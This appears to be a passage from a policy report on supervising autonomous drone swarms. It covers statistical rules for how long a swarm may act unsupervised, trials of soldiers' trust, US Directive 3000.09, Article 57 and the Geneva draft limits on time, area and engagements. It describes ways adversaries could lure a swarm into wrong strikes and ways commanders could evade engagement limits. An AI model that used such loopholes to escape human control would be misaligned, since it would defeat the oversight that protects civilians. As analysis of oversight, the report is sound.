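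An enemy, unlike the wind, looks for conditions in which the swarm fails and tries to create them, so a hundred hours without incident against scripted opponents are poor evidence of how the swarm would perform in a war. A better exercise pits the swarm against a team that chooses its own tactics and wins if the swarm makes a serious mistake. Counting the team's attempts is more useful than counting hours. If the team tries 30 times to lure the swarm into proposing a wrong target and never succeeds, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its chance of success is no more than about 10% per attempt. That estimate covers only the tricks this team thought of.

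### Corrections and near misses

A watchful operator can make an unreliable swarm look safe. If she turns back three drones that were about to leave their permitted area, the log may show 60 hours without harm. For a decision about leaving the swarm alone, each correction counts as a failure, because without an operator the drone would have left the area. With three failures in 60 hours, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.13 an hour, and the permitted interval is under five minutes.

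Some corrections were unnecessary, however, because operators often step in while a swarm is still settling. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses this problem for a safety monitor in a driverless car. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not show that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their simulation. For a swarm, they could simulate the flight without the operator's command to see whether the drones would have crossed the boundary.

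This is possible only with detailed records. In an invented example by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. They show that a log recording only "four failures" can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. With an armed swarm, one kind of mistake lets a military vehicle escape and the other leads to a proposal to attack an ambulance. The log should therefore record the type of each mistake, along with the software version, the conditions and what the sensors received.

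Near misses are also evidence, and a commander who counts only collisions would not learn of the risk until the first crash. Suppose drones passed dangerously close to each other 20 times in 60 hours without colliding. If simulations suggest that one in ten such passes ends in a collision, the unit should expect a collision about every 30 hours.

### A ladder of permission

A unit could turn these rules into stages and use each stage to gather the evidence for the next. The table illustrates this for a swarm that searches, with a person approving every strike at every stage. The unit has to log the hours in conditions like those of the coming mission.

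| Stage | What happens | To move up | To move down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of runs with jamming, lost drones and faulty sensors | No unexplained serious failure, and small test flights match the simulation | Not applicable |
| Exercise | The full swarm flies with inert weapons against a team that chooses its own tactics | 60 hours without a serious failure, and aborts that work in mid-manoeuvre | The flights no longer match the simulation |
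| Supervised use | Real missions with an operator watching throughout | 60 hours, with each necessary correction counted as a failure | A serious failure without a known cause |
| Short intervals | Up to 12 minutes alone | 150 failure-free hours in total, for 30 minutes alone | Any serious failure: constant watch until engineers find the cause, then a recalculated interval |
| Longer intervals | 30 minutes or more alone | 300 more failure-free hours for each additional hour | A serious failure or a rise in near misses |

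Simulated hours do not count towards the interval. In flocking experiments by Verdoucq and colleagues, real drones needed much stronger alignment than simulated ones to fly in formation, so a swarm with a perfect simulated record might not hold together outdoors. Simulation is better for finding faults cheaply and for testing the swarm in situations too dangerous to stage with real aircraft.

Permission falls faster than it rises in this scheme, and one failure can remove in a minute what the swarm gained over weeks. The pattern resembles that of the operators who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, but the reason is different. A week of misplaced freedom may get people killed, which is worse than spending some attention on a week of needless close watching.

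Parts of the ladder already exist. A European railway standard recommends a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed documentation of even minor changes for the two highest safety levels, according to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015). Commercial aircraft show how a record can grow in steps. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that there might be only a thousand test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had by then made over 62 million flights. The test flights are too few to support a prediction about that many flights, but together with other assurance they can support one about a small fleet's first six months. That experience then supports a prediction about a larger fleet for the next six months.

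*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this reasoning into a method for introducing a new type of system. The first stage is small enough to keep the risk acceptable, and safe operation then builds the confidence to extend it. But with weapons, people near the first missions are exposed to the swarm when the evidence for its safety is weakest. If the only argument for the first stage is that the swarm has done no harm so far, those people are part of the test. The first unsupervised missions should therefore take place where a failure would hurt nobody, such as over open sea.

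For spacecraft, a group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office has proposed a scale that rates trust alongside technical maturity. The stages in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) run from simulated to operational conditions, and the people who need convincing change from designers to testers to operators. None of these schemes sets how long a swarm may act unsupervised. The ladder in this report does, but it is only a proposal.

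### When to start again

It is harder to decide how much of the record still counts after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of keeping all the old evidence or discarding it all. Their example is a driverless car that has operated safely in a city in winter and must now do so in summer. Dangerous situations make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse.

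The method uses the least favourable result from all sets of prior beliefs consistent with a few such statements. In the example, after 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84% confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 90%. The winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving would add very little.

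So the old record is useful evidence, but much weaker than its length suggests, even when the car is the same and the new conditions are probably easier. When a swarm moves from desert to a town, the commander has no good reason to believe that conditions are "no worse", because the town has more civilians, more radio interference and more places to hide. The swarm should go back to the exercise stage for identifying vehicles in the town, but can keep most of its record on motor failures if the climate is similar.

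Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work, although these may be the most frequent change in a war. If a company can retrain its recognition software in a day, a strict rule that resets permission after every update could send the swarm back to the exercise stage every week. To limit this, the military could keep the old version in service, with the permission it has earned, while analysts run the new version on the same recorded images and compare the results. A change to the recognition software would then reset the record for identification and for anything that depends on it. A change to the rules for how drones react to their neighbours should reset nearly the whole record, because small changes in those rules can alter how the whole group flies.

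Unlike an update, a new enemy tactic comes unannounced, so the swarm may fly for weeks on a permission based on how the enemy used to fight. A unit can guard against this by letting old flight hours expire. If it counts only the last 30 days and the swarm flies four hours a day, the record never exceeds 120 hours and the interval never exceeds 24 minutes. When the unit discovers a new tactic, it should return to constant watching wherever the enemy uses it, without waiting for the old hours to expire.

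### Operator, commander and certifier

At least three parties rely on the record, and each can misjudge it separately. The operator needs to know how well the swarm is likely to perform over the next few minutes in the current weather and terrain. The commander who authorises the interval has to judge both the swarm and the operator's ability to catch its mistakes. The institution that certifies the swarm needs to know the limits of its evidence. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), written for people who test military systems, also argues that different stakeholders need different tests.

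Errors can grow as information passes between the certifier, the commander and the operator. Suppose the certifier approves 12 minutes in clear air with at least 14 drones. The commander remembers only the 12 minutes, and the operator, who has seen nothing go wrong for a month, lets the swarm run for 20. The operator may also correct the swarm several times a day but report only that the missions succeeded, so the commander sees a clean record and lengthens the interval. Every order should therefore state the conditions along with the time limit, and the operator should log every correction.

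*Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) examines trust at the tactical and operational levels for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. At the tactical level, soldiers deal with particular machines and can learn their habits in exercises. At the operational level, where headquarters coordinate whole campaigns, planners also have to judge, perhaps with the help of software, how ready a team of people and machines is. Mayer argues that operational trust therefore depends on tactical trust and adds new risks. A NATO expert group that Mayer cites wants the alliance to build AI into its strategic and operational planning, so a headquarters might one day rely on one machine to plan a mission and another to carry it out. An error in the swarm's record would then affect the plan before any operator saw it.

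Mayer also discusses a proposal by Heather Roff and David Danks to give each unit a "liaison officer" who works closely with the machine and learns how it reaches its decisions. The rest of the unit could then base their trust on that officer's judgement. This would save training time, and a specialist makes sense because a swarm's behaviour is hard to understand. But the whole unit would share any mistake the officer made about the machine.

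The same swarm may serve under allied commanders from several countries. Mayer, like Konaev and colleagues, warns that differences in how much allies trust AI could make joint operations harder. National stereotypes would be a poor guide to those differences. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of people in China and 25% in the United States said they trusted AI, but also a study of attitudes to robots in which the Americans were the most positive. Allies would do better to exchange flight logs and agree on what counts as a serious failure.

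Konaev and colleagues point out that an army's safety procedures decide whether anyone may use a faulty system again. That decision should stay with the certifying institution, whether an operator is ready to trust a swarm again after one bad flight or refuses ever to use it again.

### What soldiers' trust looks like in tests

In 2023 the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop methods for testing AI systems and measuring whether people trust them appropriately. The university's announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, said there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust at the time.

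*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events at which a US Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey collected data from 114 soldiers for CaTE. In a table-top war game, 13 soldiers planned attacks without robots, then with four armed four-legged robots and five attack drones, then with about twice as many. Others watched drones drop weapons, fought in a virtual environment or took part in three weeks of mock battles. At the mock battles, 11 members of one platoon rated their trust in an attack drone before and after training, and again after missions at two levels of command. Researchers also lived alongside soldiers for a month and recorded them with body cameras.

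The main result so far concerns the questionnaire, in which soldiers, among other things, compared the AI with a "battle buddy" in tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. A statistical analysis sorted the answers into four groups. The first three concerned whether the machine follows the plan and works, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because positive statements about trust counted against it. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and partly blame questions that were confusing or asked two things at once.

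A trust questionnaire needs to be paired with a record of how the machines performed, because its scores alone don't show whether low trust is justified. At the live-fire event, for example, eighteen soldiers in three groups used drones to drop training rounds, with varying success, until all three drones were broken. One of the four-legged robots also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it completed a round of practice. If the soldiers' trust fell afterwards, that could have been an accurate judgment of the machines.

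The same difficulty affects an earlier army experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that four crews operating armed robotic vehicles often reached qualifying scores in live gunnery. Three crews scored between 600 and 685 out of 700, while the least experienced crew scored 299. Yet on a scale of 1 to 7, the crews' average ratings of the vehicles' intelligence, safety, trustworthiness and autonomy were all below 4, and the vehicles' operators rated their trustworthiness at only 1.6.

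This was probably only partly disuse, if at all, because the technology was new, had faults and limited the vehicles' speed when they drove themselves. The soldiers also did many tasks by hand, so the scores reflect their skill as much as the robots' performance. The gunners gave the self-driving function a low rating although they had not used it, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators influenced them. If so, opinions spread through a crew much as Roff and Danks hope they would spread from a liaison officer, whether or not good evidence supports them.

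Measuring trust during a mission is more promising than asking about it afterwards. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people search a simulated Houston for tornado survivors with four or eight drones. Software recommended flight paths, and every three minutes the quality of its advice switched between good and poor without warning. Participants could update a trust score at any time. When they reported high trust, they more often behaved as if they trusted the advice, which suggests that the score has some validity. They did worse at the rescue with eight drones and a larger area. Only five of the 28 had operated drones before, and the drones worked as separate aircraft, not as a swarm.

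Measuring an operator's calibration requires predictions that someone can check. Before each interval, she could estimate what percentage of the vehicles in the area the swarm will find and how likely a serious failure is. After 50 intervals, the unit could compare her estimates with the results for each condition. If she expects the swarm to find 90% of vehicles in both clear air and fog, but it finds 90% in clear air and 60% in fog, she needs training on fog. None of the soldier experiments described here did this, although it would require little more than a form and a good flight log.

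Training also has to include failures. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulated flight in which all 25 pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alarm, although the other engine readings were normal. They missed 55% of other automation failures, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice them. Experience with reliable equipment evidently does not prepare people for its failures. A swarm exercise could include unannounced faults, such as a false position or a wrong label, and require the operator to catch a set share of them before she may supervise longer intervals of autonomous action.

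Soldiers seem inclined to keep the permission high in the chain of command. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) summarises opinions that the same laboratory collected from them between December 2023 and September 2024. They mostly wanted a company (perhaps 100 to 200 people) or a larger formation to hold autonomous weapons and lend them to smaller units as needed. They also asked for emergency stops and displays of the system's status. One wrote, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". These preferences don't show that company commanders make better decisions, but a company commander would see the records of several platoons and so learn of a fault sooner.

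CaTE's work was unfinished in the latest accounts. It issued a guidebook in April 2025 on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, according to an online summary, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). The army laboratory was still analysing its recordings in 2025, and Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote that fully interpreting the data would depend on future funding. They published no figures for how much the soldiers trusted the weapons or how well that trust matched the weapons' performance.

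### When there is no time to collect evidence

Soldiers in a war may find this unrealistic. One swarm that flies four hours a day would need 20 months to collect 2,400 hours, and by then its software and the enemy would have changed many times. A side that waits may lose people the swarm could have saved.

This objection is strong against requiring a swarm to qualify for eight hours without intervention before it is used at all, but shorter intervals require far fewer flying hours. Ten swarms flying four hours a day collect 60 hours in a day and a half. War also produces flying hours faster than any test programme, if units record them properly and share them. An operator can watch the first missions throughout, so the swarm is useful while the record grows.

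A commander in a desperate position can also accept more risk. After 60 failure-free hours, the swarm may run for 12 minutes at a 1% risk of serious failure, or for about two hours at 10%. Two hours may be the right choice if the alternative is losing a town. With this calculation, the commander has to accept the 10% risk openly instead of calling the swarm reliable because the situation is urgent. The calculation does not settle whether civilians under the flight path should bear that risk.

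No realistic record is long enough to justify letting a swarm attack without human review. To show that it strikes a wrong target less than once in 10,000 attacks, testers would need about 30,000 attacks without a mistake, all in similar conditions and against an enemy who has not adapted. An army at war might make that many attacks, but it could not confirm that every target was correct, because the wreckage is often behind enemy lines. Urgency is no substitute for this evidence, so permission to attack has to depend on human review or on limits that make a wrong strike nearly impossible, such as confining attacks to an area that civilians cannot enter.

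## Limits on time, area and targets in military policy and law

United States military policy and a draft international text both require limits on the time and space in which an autonomous weapon operates. Governments are negotiating over whether to put such limits into a treaty. Neither the policy nor the draft specifies a number of minutes or square kilometres, so a unit following them would still have to work out its own limits.

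### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required testing and training to ensure that a weapon finishes its engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must break off or get more input from its operator before continuing. The next version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), added geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to this requirement. A commander can now use the same clause to confine a swarm to one valley, to daylight or to winds below 10 metres a second.

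Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, thinks the revision as a whole clarified the policy more than it changed it. But the added words did change this clause. Drones that attacked on schedule in the wrong valley would have satisfied the 2012 wording, although they would have broken other rules.

The 2023 revision also weakened the testing requirement. Tests previously had to "ensure" that weapons kept to these limits, but now they have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer wording is more accurate, because even 60 hours without a failure only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. However, the directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It puts a senior official in charge of research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but does not set those thresholds.

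The clause is hard for a swarm to meet. Suppose a commander wants an attack finished by 10:20, inside a square two kilometres wide. Every armed drone has to store the deadline and the boundary, because it can't get them from the ground station if the link fails. It also has to predict whether it can finish in time. A drone that is 1,800 metres from its target at 10:19, flying at 20 metres a second, would arrive half a minute late, so it must break off or ask for more time. If a jammer has cut the link, it can only break off. Another drone 1,000 metres from the target could still arrive with ten seconds to spare, so whether the swarm meets its deadline depends on how the drones divide the work. Testers can't establish that by flying one drone. The 2012 testing rules covered this problem in general terms by requiring "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex surroundings.

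The clause requires a weapon to keep to a limit, but it does not require the limit to be short. If a commander intends the swarm to hunt for targets until its batteries run out, a swarm that does so complies. There is also no rule on who sets the limit. The clause refers to the intentions of "commander and operator" as if they were always the same, and it does not cover cases where they differ or where nobody has stated a figure.

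The clause also leaves unclear what the time limit covers. If an engagement is a single use of force, the clause limits only the attack, not the search before it, so a swarm could search for six hours and still comply if each attack lasted no more than a minute. On a wider reading, every engagement must fall within one period that the commander had in mind at launch. A commander could settle the matter by stating in the order when permission to attack expires and how long any one attack may last.

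### Which swarms need senior approval

Under the 2023 text, three senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. This is a simple version of resetting a swarm's record when conditions change. Someone still has to decide whether a recognition model retrained overnight differs "substantially" from the old one.

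One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they select only objects, not people. The argument from speed is strongest for this kind of task. Another exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, so a swarm whose operator picks every target would qualify.

The two versions of the policy treat a lost link differently in this exemption, but with much the same result. The 2012 version stated that a semi-autonomous drone must not start choosing its own targets when communications fail. The 2023 exemption omits that sentence and covers only weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. A drone designed to pick new targets under jamming has such a mode, so it falls outside the exemption and needs senior approval, as it did under the 2012 policy.

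The directive does not cover unarmed drones, so it would place no limit on a scouting swarm that searched for a whole day, even if the swarm's pictures determined where a separate missile went.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 2012 text also set a deadline, but it gave the department five years to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive.

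The memorandum orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. A strict reading of that definition would rule out an attack by a swarm that nobody can reach, while a looser reading, in which limits set before launch count as control, would allow it. Robustness includes performing outside the intended operating conditions. That is a sensible goal for engineers but a poor reason to widen what a swarm is permitted to do, because testers have not measured how it performs outside those conditions.

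A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He said the existing directive keeps weapons "geographically delimited in use" and allows people to terminate them. He asked six questions, none directly about the clause on time and area, and requested answers by 26 June. He wanted to know how the new text would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was responsible for reducing civilian harm. He also asked how the Pentagon was weighing speed against enemy manipulation, and whether it had assessed the risk that an adversary would use an incident with an autonomous weapon to cost the United States its bases or overflight rights. An enemy could therefore have a motive to lure a swarm into a wrong strike even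 when the strike does no military damage.

Gallego had received no answer when he spoke to the news outlet NOTUS the following week. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, but it does not require a human in the loop. The official's statement is true only if launching a weapon counts as being in the loop, and by that definition a person who launched a swarm that no one could call back would also be in the loop.

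Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force. He and Nguyen wrote in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that an update made sense given the pace of the technology, but that what mattered was its content, which was not yet public.

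As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the department still appears not to have published an updated directive. The Pentagon memo on the new Autonomous Warfare Command that Vincent obtained required guidance to the forces by 4 December and talks with Congress by the end of the month, but her account of it mentions no new directive. It is therefore unknown whether the clause on time and area survives. The lack of a public directive is little evidence either way, because the department may have missed its deadline or issued a directive without publishing it.

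The rewrite could change the clause's effect without changing its wording. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need updating. CSIS wants to treat a whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then probably cover the unarmed scouts along with the missile.

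Congress may write part of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would make the directive's review process and its rule on human judgement legal requirements, and would require that operators can supervise a weapon and stop its operation. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A unit needs this kind of evidence to decide how long its swarm may run. None of the provisions Liang lists sets a maximum time or area. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law.

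### The duty to call off an attack

The law of war applies to a swarm whatever the directive contains. The central rule is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must first do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must not launch the attack if they should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

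The duty continues after launch. People must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, though its military's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

Suppose that at 10:00 a commander approves an attack on three army fuel trucks in a farmyard. At 10:05 a school bus pulls in beside them. If an operator sees the bus on her screen and can still reach the drones, she must stop the attack. But suppose the link is dead and the recognition software has no label for a bus. One drone's camera has recorded it, but no person knows the bus is there.

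Whether the bus has "become apparent" is then arguable, because the duty falls on people and no person has learned anything new. But if that were enough to excuse the commander, any commander could escape the duty by arranging not to look. It is better to examine the decision at 10:00, when the duties to verify the target and choose the means of attack also applied. A commander who sends a weapon that cannot detect a bus, on a mission nobody can call off, needs some other reason to expect that no bus will come, and a short time limit can provide one.

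How much a time limit helps depends on the traffic. If civilian vehicles reach the farmyard at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes of the commander's last look is

1 − e^(−t/120).

At the farm, the chance that a civilian vehicle has arrived is 4% after five minutes, 22% after half an hour and 63% after two hours. In a town street where a civilian vehicle passes every minute, the chance reaches 4% after two and a half seconds. The same approval therefore goes out of date much sooner in the town than at the farm. Article 57 does not set an acceptable percentage, and a vehicle's arrival doesn't mean that anyone in it will be hurt, so the commander still has to judge the likely harm. Lawyers cannot derive one permitted interval for all swarms from the article, because the chance of an arrival rises much faster in some places than in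 others.

### How many strikes one decision can cover

The commander at least knew about the three trucks. The harder legal dispute is over how many later engagements a single human judgement can cover when a swarm finds its own targets after launch.

On a broad reading of the protocol, one human decision is enough for a whole swarm operation. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and an artillery barrage of a hundred shells can be one attack. A cruise missile may fly for two hours after the last human decision about it. Article 57 does not require a separate human decision for every explosion. If the commander knows the weapon, the area and the kinds of vehicle there, she can judge the whole operation in advance and take responsibility for all of it.

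On a narrow reading, these comparisons fail because the artillery officer and the missile planner know where their weapons will land, so they can check what is next to the target. A commander who sends a swarm to destroy any rocket launcher in 100 square kilometres doesn't know whether the launcher will be in a wood or beside a clinic. Article 57 requires her to weigh the civilian harm of an attack, but she has no facts to weigh until the swarm finds a launcher. On this reading, a person must make a new judgement when the target appears, or at least when its surroundings differ from those the commander had in mind.

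The narrow reading fits the purpose of the rule better when the area is large or people live in it. The case for it is weaker over open sea, where any launcher the swarm might find would be on a warship and the surroundings hardly vary. Article 51 of the protocol also limits the broad reading, because it prohibits treating several clearly separate military targets in a town or village as one target for bombardment. A commander could therefore not count a swarm's attacks on five vehicles across a town as a single attack by defining one area that contains them all.

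### What the Red Cross proposes

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role under the Geneva Conventions, has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and prohibit using any autonomous weapon against people. It recommends four kinds of limit on other autonomous weapons. States should restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. They should limit the duration, geographical area and scale of use so that a person can exercise judgement about a specific attack. They should use the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. They should also ensure that people can supervise the weapons, intervene in time and switch them off.

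The ICRC thus treats limits on duration and area as ways to keep the commander's knowledge valid. A commander can use facts to judge what will happen in one field over ten minutes, but would mostly be guessing about a province over a week. The proposal also gives no numbers, which is reasonable because conditions in the farmyard and the town differ so much. Its restriction to places without civilians would prevent most of the difficult cases in this section. It would also exclude the towns where much of the fighting in Ukraine takes place, so an army that expects to fight in towns will resist it.

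### Paragraph 7 of the Geneva draft

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) produced a draft, *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. Agreement on the draft was provisional, with no part settled until the whole is agreed.

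The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. Paragraph 7 of the same part lists how states should keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They should restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out autonomously. They should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

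A commander might be able to foresee a swarm's effects on a ten-minute mission but not on a ten-hour one. The prohibition would then apply to the longer mission, even though paragraph 7 is only advice and uses "should" rather than the binding "shall". A state that ignored paragraph 7 would still have to explain how else it had anticipated the swarm's effects.

Two other parts of paragraph 7 affect swarms. Under the first, a weapon should not be able to change its own mission significantly without human involvement. This would affect software like Scaleout's, which can redirect a drone to a more valuable target, and any swarm that moves its search when it finds a clue. The draft doesn't define "significantly". If moving from one road to the next counts, hardly any swarm could comply. If only a change of target type counts, a swarm could follow a convoy into a village, as long as it stayed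 inside the perimeter. Under the second, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it should have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" means that a swarm no operator can reach would comply if each drone blew itself up at the end of the mission, so this item doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop a swarm during its mission.

| | Department of Defense, 2012 | Department of Defense, 2023 | GGE on LAWS, 2025 | Red Cross |
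|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | As commander and operator intend | As commander and operator intend | States should restrict it | States must restrict it |
| Area | Not in the clause | As commander and operator intend | Defined perimeter | States must restrict it |
| Number of engagements | No limit | No limit | States should restrict it | Part of the limit on scale |
| Targets | No people, in exempt defensive systems | Objects only, in exempt defensive systems | Military objects | Objects military by nature; never people |
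| Status | Replaced in 2023 | Policy under revision | Provisional draft | Proposal for a treaty |

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work, but on 21 November they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the legal news service Jurist. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states that opposed the mandate. The parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Jurist does not report how much of paragraph 7 the experts kept in their September 2026 report, so the December 2025 wording may not be the latest.

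According to Jurist, Russia holds that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, and that the group has to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. The argument for these positions is serious, because the duties in Article 57 apply to any type of weapon, and the draft itself confirms that humanitarian law covers future weapons as much as old ones. A commander who releases a swarm in a town with no idea what it will hit is probably already breaking the law. New fixed limits might also forbid uses that would do little harm, such as a long patrol over empty sea.

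A majority of the governments taking part held that existing law was written without automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", since the need for consensus ruled out anything stronger.

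The two sides differ in practice in what someone would have to prove. Under existing law, people investigating a wrong strike must show that the commander neglected a feasible precaution in that attack, which is hard when the standard is as general as "everything feasible". Under a binding version of paragraph 7, launching a swarm with no limit on time or area would itself be a breach, even before the swarm had hurt anyone. The commander would have to put a figure in the order, and lawyers could then argue about whether it was reasonable.

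National policy can also set such limits, as Directive 3000.09 does, without waiting for Russia to agree. But a president was able to order the directive's revision within 90 days, and other countries have no say in the result. A treaty would be harder to undo, but it would also be hard to verify, because an army could remove a limit from its drones' software within hours without foreign inspectors knowing. Compliance with Article 57 is also hard to verify before an attack. After an attack, investigators could at least compare the flight log with a written limit.

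Parties to this convention have agreed on numerical limits before, in its 1996 amended protocol on mines. The protocol requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. The United States and Russia both accepted it. It combines a time limit with a required reliability, which neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Geneva draft does. A single time limit suits mines better than swarms, since a mine stays where it lands while a swarm can cover several kilometres in minutes. But states could agree on how reliably a swarm must stop and let each commander set the time.

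### Counting engagements in one swarm

If the experts keep a limit on the "number of engagements", they will have to decide what it applies to. When 20 quadcopters, four of them armed, searched farmland for a radar vehicle, the operator approved each strike. A person therefore selected every target, and the limit on autonomous engagements would not apply. Suppose instead that the armed drones may attack military vehicles without review, and that the state has set a limit of two engagements per weapon system.

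The draft describes an autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components. Drones that share information and divide up targets fit that description, so the whole swarm would most naturally count as one system and be allowed two strikes. But each armed drone is a weapon with its own sensor and software, and a government could claim that each is a separate system, which would allow eight strikes. If every drone carries one warhead and destroys itself on impact, it can attack only once, so a limit of two strikes per drone would have no effect.

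If engagements are counted per swarm, a swarm that splits in two might count as two separate systems, each allowed two engagements. An enemy that split the swarm by jamming it could therefore double the number of attacks the rule allows. A commander could also exploit the rule by launching 40 drones as ten swarms of four, which would raise the limit from two engagements to 20.

The word "engagement" is just as unclear. In the Maryland demonstration, five drones struck one tank, which was one engagement if counted by target and five if counted by impact. Counting by target could let a swarm destroy a convoy of 12 trucks as a single engagement if its operators treat the convoy as one target. Each warhead is a separate risk to people living nearby, wherever it was aimed, which favours counting weapons released. But if the purpose is to limit how many targeting decisions the software makes alone,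 counting the separate vehicles makes more sense.

Limits on duration and area have the same problem if they apply to each drone rather than to the whole swarm. If each quadcopter can fly for 30 minutes and replacements keep arriving, no drone exceeds a 30-minute limit, but the swarm can hunt for targets all night. If each drone must stay within a kilometre of its starting point, drones launched from a line of trucks could cover a whole district.

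A workable rule would apply all the limits to each human decision rather than to each drone. An order might allow all the drones launched under it, combined, to attack at most two vehicles with at most four warheads, inside one marked square and until 10:40. Replacement drones could use only what remained of that allowance. Before launch, the commander would also assign each pair of armed drones its own half of the square and a limit of one vehicle, so that the swarm would stay within the totals even if it split.

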